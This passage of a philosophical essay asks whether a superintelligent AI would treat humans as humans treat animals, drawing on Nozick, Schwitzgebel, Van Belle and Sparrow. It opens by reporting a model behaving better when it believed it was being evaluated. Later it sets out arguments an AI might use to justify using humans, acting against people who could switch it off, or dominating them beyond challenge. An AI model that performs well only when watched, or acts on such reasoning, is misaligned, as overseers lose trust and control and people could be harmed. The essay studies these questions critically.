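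Brazilek and colleagues also found that telling Claude Sonnet 5 it was taking part in an evaluation cut the share of animals it drove over from 19% to 10%. Telling it that they were scoring its treatment of animals cut the share to below 1%. A model that behaves better when it believes someone is checking may be acting mainly to score well. Humans also behave better when they think someone is checking, and many of them have some real concern as well.

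Researchers can also look for care in unfamiliar cases. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the second version of AnimalHarmBench includes questions about encounters with fictional species, so that a model can't do well just by repeating what people say about dogs. The reviewer who examined that test also trained a model on just over 800 remarks to answer as an opponent of speciesism. The model took that view in response to four of nine similar remarks but none of three ordinary requests. The reviewer had meant the effect to be slight, but a developer who tested the model only on similar remarks could easily have overestimated how far it spread.

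Some training methods seem to carry over to new situations better than others. Brazilek and colleagues cite research at Anthropic finding that standard training on chat conversations did not reliably carry over. Training on synthetic documents improved the model's behaviour in conversation and when it acted on its own. Researchers might eventually be able to tell whether a model has a goal or is only acting as if it does by examining the activity inside it while it makes a choice. For now, they mostly have to rely on what the model does and on the reasons it writes down, which may not be the real ones.

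An imitation of kindness would protect people as well as real kindness if it held up in every situation, but a model needs examples to imitate. Human writing has countless examples of how a decent person treats a dog, a child or a stranger, but outside fiction such as Banks's novels, it has none of how a decent person behaves after gaining power over everyone else and no longer needing them.

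## Would an AI that reasoned morally treat humans as humans treat animals?

People often defend eating animals or experimenting on them by saying that humans have greater mental capacities. Suppose an AI cares about acting justifiably and works out what it may do to weaker beings from the reasons humans give for their own conduct. It might argue as follows:

1. Humans may use animals for their own benefit because humans have greater cognitive capacities.
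2. If greater cognitive capacities entitle one kind of being to use another, a superintelligence would be entitled to use humans.
3. Humans deny that a superintelligence would be entitled to use them.
4. So humans must give up the first claim or find a ground for using animals that wouldn't also let a superintelligence use humans.

This argument doesn't depend on AI having human appetites, so it avoids the main weakness of comparisons with pigs and ants. But it is about what an AI would be justified in doing, so it predicts behaviour only if the AI acts on its moral conclusions.

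It also doesn't show which belief to change. Nozick, in *Constraints and Animals*, imagines someone who enjoys swinging a baseball bat but can only do it where each swing smashes a cow's skull. A meat-eater who can't find a principle that permits eating steak but forbids the swing might give up steak, or might decide that the swing is acceptable. Similarly, someone could keep the first claim above and accept that a superintelligence is permitted to use humans. Few people would choose this, but an AI might, because it would lose nothing.

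### Nozick's superior beings

*Constraints and Animals* is an excerpt from a book of political philosophy in which Robert Nozick also asks whether beings from another galaxy might stand to humans as humans are thought to stand to animals. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, distinguishes three kinds of moral status, which is the standing of a being whose interests count for their own sake:

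- Status 1: nobody may sacrifice the being for any other organism's sake.
- Status 2: others may sacrifice it, but only for beings higher on the scale.
- Status 3: others may sacrifice it for beings at its own level or higher.

Most people would give humans status 1 and animals status 3. Nozick suggests that humans might have status 2. If so, people would never have noticed, because without higher beings around, statuses 1 and 2 give the same answer in every case anyone has faced. People formed the widespread conviction that nobody may use them as mere means when no superintelligence existed, so it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence may do.

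Nozick then imagines aliens who pass through every stage of moral development that psychologists have found in humans, followed by fourteen more. They say that their mature morality allows them to sacrifice humans, at least to preserve their own higher capacities, and that they didn't recognise this when they were children. They can't explain the later stages to humans. Nozick points out that a later stage isn't necessarily better, since senility also comes after other stages. But humans know that they can be wrong about morality, so they couldn't simply dismiss the aliens. A superintelligence could make the same claim, and humans might be unable to tell whether it had discovered a moral truth or invented a clever excuse.

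Nozick also discusses a position he calls "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows people to use animals when the total benefit is greater than the animals' loss, but forbids using people for the benefit of others. A superintelligence could apply the same rule with superintelligences in the place of people and humans in the place of animals. If it followed the rule strictly, it would probably treat humans better than humans treat chickens. Nozick thinks the extra pleasure Americans get from eating meat doesn't justify killing animals for it.

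The rule protects humans much less if the AI always has more to gain. Nozick uses the term *utility monsters* for beings who gain enormously more from a sacrifice than their victims lose. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines an AI capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human. If only the amount of pleasure mattered, one such AI would count for more than a hundred times as much as all eight billion humans combined. Nozick thinks a rule that almost always sacrifices animals to people makes animals too subordinate, and humans could make the same objection to a rule that almost always sacrificed them to AIs.

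### Is there a line that protects humans but not pigs?

The usual alternative to ranking beings by ability is a threshold, above which every being has full and equal moral status, however much more of the relevant capacity it has. People already think this way about each other. Schwitzgebel observes in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that nobody normally gives more moral consideration to people who feel joy and misery more intensely, or to those who reason better. Under a threshold view, a superintelligence would have the same moral status as a human, however far its capacities exceeded the threshold.

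Anyone who draws a moral line between beings has to say where it falls and why it matters. Nozick doubts that high intelligence alone is a reason for others to limit how they treat a being. His own answer, quoted in Essential Scholars (2022), is that people can shape their lives according to an overall plan, and only a being that can do this can have a meaningful life. Humans would still have that ability if they met something more intelligent. But a superintelligence might see a human career as humans see a squirrel's store of nuts, and draw its own line above both humans and squirrels.

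Where humans draw the line also affects what they may do to animals. If being able to suffer is enough, a superintelligence would have little basis for excluding humans, but pigs and hens would count too. Requiring a being to have life plans probably excludes pigs, but it also excludes babies, unless they qualify in some other way, such as through what they will become. In general, the less humans require of a being before they respect it, the safer they are from a superior being that reasons as they do, and the more they have to change how they treat animals.

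Schwitzgebel thinks a superhuman being might still rise above the threshold. It might have so much more of the relevant capacity that the difference became one of kind, or it might have a capacity humans can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't conceive of cryptocurrency. Someone who thinks moral status depends on a single thing, such as pleasure, can reject this second possibility, but someone who thinks it depends on several things has no clear reason to believe that humans have all of them.

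Equal status might not protect humans even if the AI sincerely accepted it. Schwitzgebel describes a "fission-fusion monster", an AI that divides into a thousand copies on Tuesday and merges back into one on Wednesday. If each copy counts as a person, an AI could respect "one person, one vote" and still outvote humanity by making enough copies. But if all the copies share one vote, a copy that wants to go on living separately has only a tiny fraction of a vote.

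Species membership is a line that no amount of intelligence would let an AI cross, but an AI could draw a similar line. If humans may use pigs because pigs aren't human, an AI could use humans because they aren't AIs. Schwitzgebel calls it "noxious bigotry" to deny equal status to an AI that resembled humans in every relevant psychological and social way. Loyalty to one's own kind is easier to defend as a reason to help some beings first than as a reason to use others. A father may rescue his own child before a stranger's, but he may not kill the stranger's child for organs. An AI with that kind of loyalty might save other AIs from a fire before humans, without farming humans or taking their land.

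A reader of *Superhuman Moral Standing* proposes self-defence, rather than rank, as a justification for harming animals or AIs. People kill or fence in animals that threaten them, and the reader thinks they would be right to exterminate cows that became clever enough to plot an uprising. By the same reasoning, they could destroy a threatening AI. This argument doesn't justify eating hens, which threaten nobody. It would also let an AI act against humans who could switch it off or build a rival. Soares gives that threat as one reason to expect an AI to kill humans.

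### Do creations owe anything to their makers?

Humans could also claim special treatment because AI owes its existence to them. Philosophers who have considered this argument mostly think that creators have obligations to those they create, rather than the reverse. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that humans would probably have more obligations to AIs they had created than to human strangers, as parents do to their children. Nozick imagines a couple who have an extra child in order to eat it when it is three, and who argue that the child is better off than if it had never existed. He replies that once people exist, they have claims even against creators who made them in order to violate those claims.

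Adult children may owe their parents something for raising them, but that depends on how well they were cared for. Humans who built AIs to do unpaid work and deleted them afterwards would have a weak claim to their gratitude. If today's AI systems have no experiences, they have no grievance, but it is also hard to see what they would be grateful for.

### Eight principles for a sentient superintelligence

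Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, asks how an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with feelings might judge humans. He looks for precedents in the ethics of animals, extraterrestrials and AI, finds few that take the superior being's point of view, and proposes eight principles. He rates his confidence in each and says no empirical evidence supports them. The last column of the table gives a likely consequence of each principle.

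| Principle | Van Belle's confidence | What it could mean for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Treat inferior beings as you hope superior ones will treat you | High | Good treatment, if the AI expects to have superiors |
| More sentient beings are more moral | Low | Good treatment |
| More sentient beings make finer moral distinctions | High | The AI judges people one by one |
| Superior beings vary more in their morality | High | Some AIs are kinder than any human, and some crueller |
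| Preserve species in case something valuable dies with them | High | Humanity survives, but perhaps in small numbers |
| Protect a being if you aren't sure how sentient it is | High | Some protection |
| Care for parents and offspring | Low | Little credit for having made AI |
| Give less sentient beings fewer rights and resources | High | AIs put their own needs first |

These principles don't give us a forecast, because they support different predictions and Van Belle doesn't say how an AI would weigh them. Accepting the last principle comes close to accepting the first step of the consistency argument, though the principle gives humans a smaller share rather than none.

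He concludes that humanity's standing may depend partly on how people build AI, how well they behave, and whether they have something AI would value, such as the experience of living in a body. But he assumes that the AI has moral beliefs and acts on them, so his conclusions don't apply to the indifferent AI that Hawking and Soares fear.

### Would AI repay good treatment?

Van Belle's advice to behave better before AI judges us could work in two ways. AI might learn from the example people set, or it might repay them for what they did. People who say that kindness to animals or AI will earn humans better treatment often don't distinguish learning from repayment.

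The example of treating animals well could influence an AI that had no sense of debt, because developers train models on what people write. But a model would learn nothing from a reform of hen farming that nobody wrote about. It might also learn a narrower lesson than people intended. Nozick discusses the old claim that cruelty to animals makes people crueller to each other, and asks whether butchers commit more murders. He doesn't see why anyone who grasps the difference between animals and people should confuse the two, though he accepts that only evidence can settle the question. If he is right, an AI could learn to be gentle with hens and draw no conclusion about humans, so the example would have to teach the more general principle that the strong shouldn't use the weak.

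Reciprocity usually works between parties who expect to need each other again. A superintelligence that no longer needed humans would repay them only out of gratitude or a sense of justice, and it might have neither. An AI could repay people directly only for how they had treated AI. If it also repaid them on behalf of animals, it would presumably consider the whole record, including factory farming. It might give little weight to a few years of better behaviour adopted for fear of being judged.

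Van Belle's first principle, which he calls "recurprocity", avoids some of these problems. A superintelligence may meet or create something superior to itself, so it has a reason to treat humans as it hopes its successor will treat it. However, an AI that builds its successor can try to give it suitable goals directly. Kindness to humans would help only if the successor was inclined to copy or reward it. An AI that expected no superior would not have this reason.

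Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, argues that humanity should align itself with AI's needs as well as aligning AI with its own. He sees similarities between colonialism and how people exploit intelligent machines, and suggests that treating these machines differently could create a bright future for humans too.

But generosity could be dangerous if the AI didn't return it. Schwitzgebel points out that researchers may want to test an AI in a simulated world that it mistakes for the real one. If the AI is a person, the test is a serious deception, and switching the AI off might be killing a person. But if people gave up such tests to gain an AI's goodwill, they would lose a way to find out whether the AI meant them well.

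Schwitzgebel's own reason for taking care is that an AI might be a person, which matters whether or not it would treat us well in return. He compares saving $10 a month by deleting an AI that has a 15% chance of being a person to saving the same amount by exposing a human to a 15% risk of death. He and Garza would prefer that developers not build AIs whose moral status is unclear.

### Understanding the argument without caring

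If the orthogonality thesis is true, an AI could understand every argument in this debate without being motivated by any of them. It might write a better defence of human rights than any philosopher has and still go on using humans, because its goals gave it no reason to care whether its actions were justified.

People sometimes behave a little like this. Piazza and Loughnan found that learning that pigs are clever raises people's own concern for them only a little. If people eat pigs because they like bacon, and mention intelligence only when asked to justify it, refuting that justification won't help pigs much. An AI that wanted land might treat moral arguments the same way.

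Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. Some of them add that a fully rational agent who recognised these truths would act on them. In support, they can point to goals that seem irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows all the facts and plans well, but most people think something is wrong with what he wants. If goals can be mistaken in this way, a mind that reasoned far better than ours might correct its goals as it would correct a false belief.

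Bostrom answers that he uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could have a great deal of this skill and still lack whatever further rationality the realist has in mind. The realist can deny that such a system is truly rational, but it could still take people's land.

Even if the realists are right about motivation, the moral truth might not favour humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review three recent books about the moral status of animals and machines in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025). They think all three contain principles that could imply giving human interests far lower priority than those of animals or near-future AI systems, although the books recommend fairly conservative policies. They add that readers might instead conclude that the principles are flawed. An AI that discovered and obeyed the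 moral truth could therefore leave humans worse off than one that had learned to look after them.

### Sparrow on kind masters

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks humans would be an AI's slaves even if it accepted them as its moral equals, cared about them and looked after them well. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we are lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets".

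Sparrow relies on the work of Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, which holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in choices another party is in a position to make, and the greater that capacity, the greater the domination. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take account of what the weaker one wants or needs. Because domination depends on what the stronger party *can* do, good intentions don't remove it. Even an owner who gives a dog the run of the house dominates it, because the owner can withdraw that permission at any time.

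One reply is that a friendly AI would interfere with people only when doing so served their interests. Sparrow answers that the same is true of a benevolent dictator. He argues that power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can challenge its decisions and stop those that don't convince them. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but most writers on superintelligence assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit it.

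Sparrow also considers an AI that is guaranteed never to want to harm people. He admits that this case stretches republican ideas to their limits, but he thinks humans would still be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it ever wanted to. In his view, they would be free only if the AI were unable to act against them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also warns that if the AI's goals were fixed forever, people could never correct a mistake in them.

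Under Pettit's test, people are free in practice if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects humans to fail this test because they would have good reason to please the AI, just as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them.

Babies fail the same test, yet nobody thinks a loving mother has enslaved her child. But children grow up, and a court can take a child away from a cruel parent. Humans would have neither protection under a single superintelligence. They might have something like a court's protection if several AIs of similar strength held one another to rules that people could invoke. Russell's proposal for machines that let people switch them off would also give humans a way to contest decisions, if it worked. Sparrow argues, however, that a superintelligence would defer to people only for as long as it wanted to.

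A devoted AI could also take over people's lives without overruling them. Nozick imagines a "result machine" that brings about whatever its user would have achieved, and he finds the idea of machines living our lives for us disturbing.

By Sparrow's argument, being well kept by an AI and going extinct are both bad outcomes for humanity, though almost everyone would prefer the first. He allows that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks they should regard that prospect as a threat. He concludes that anyone who believes AI research could produce a superintelligence should reconsider doing the research at all, because humans wouldn't be free even if the superintelligence were friendly.
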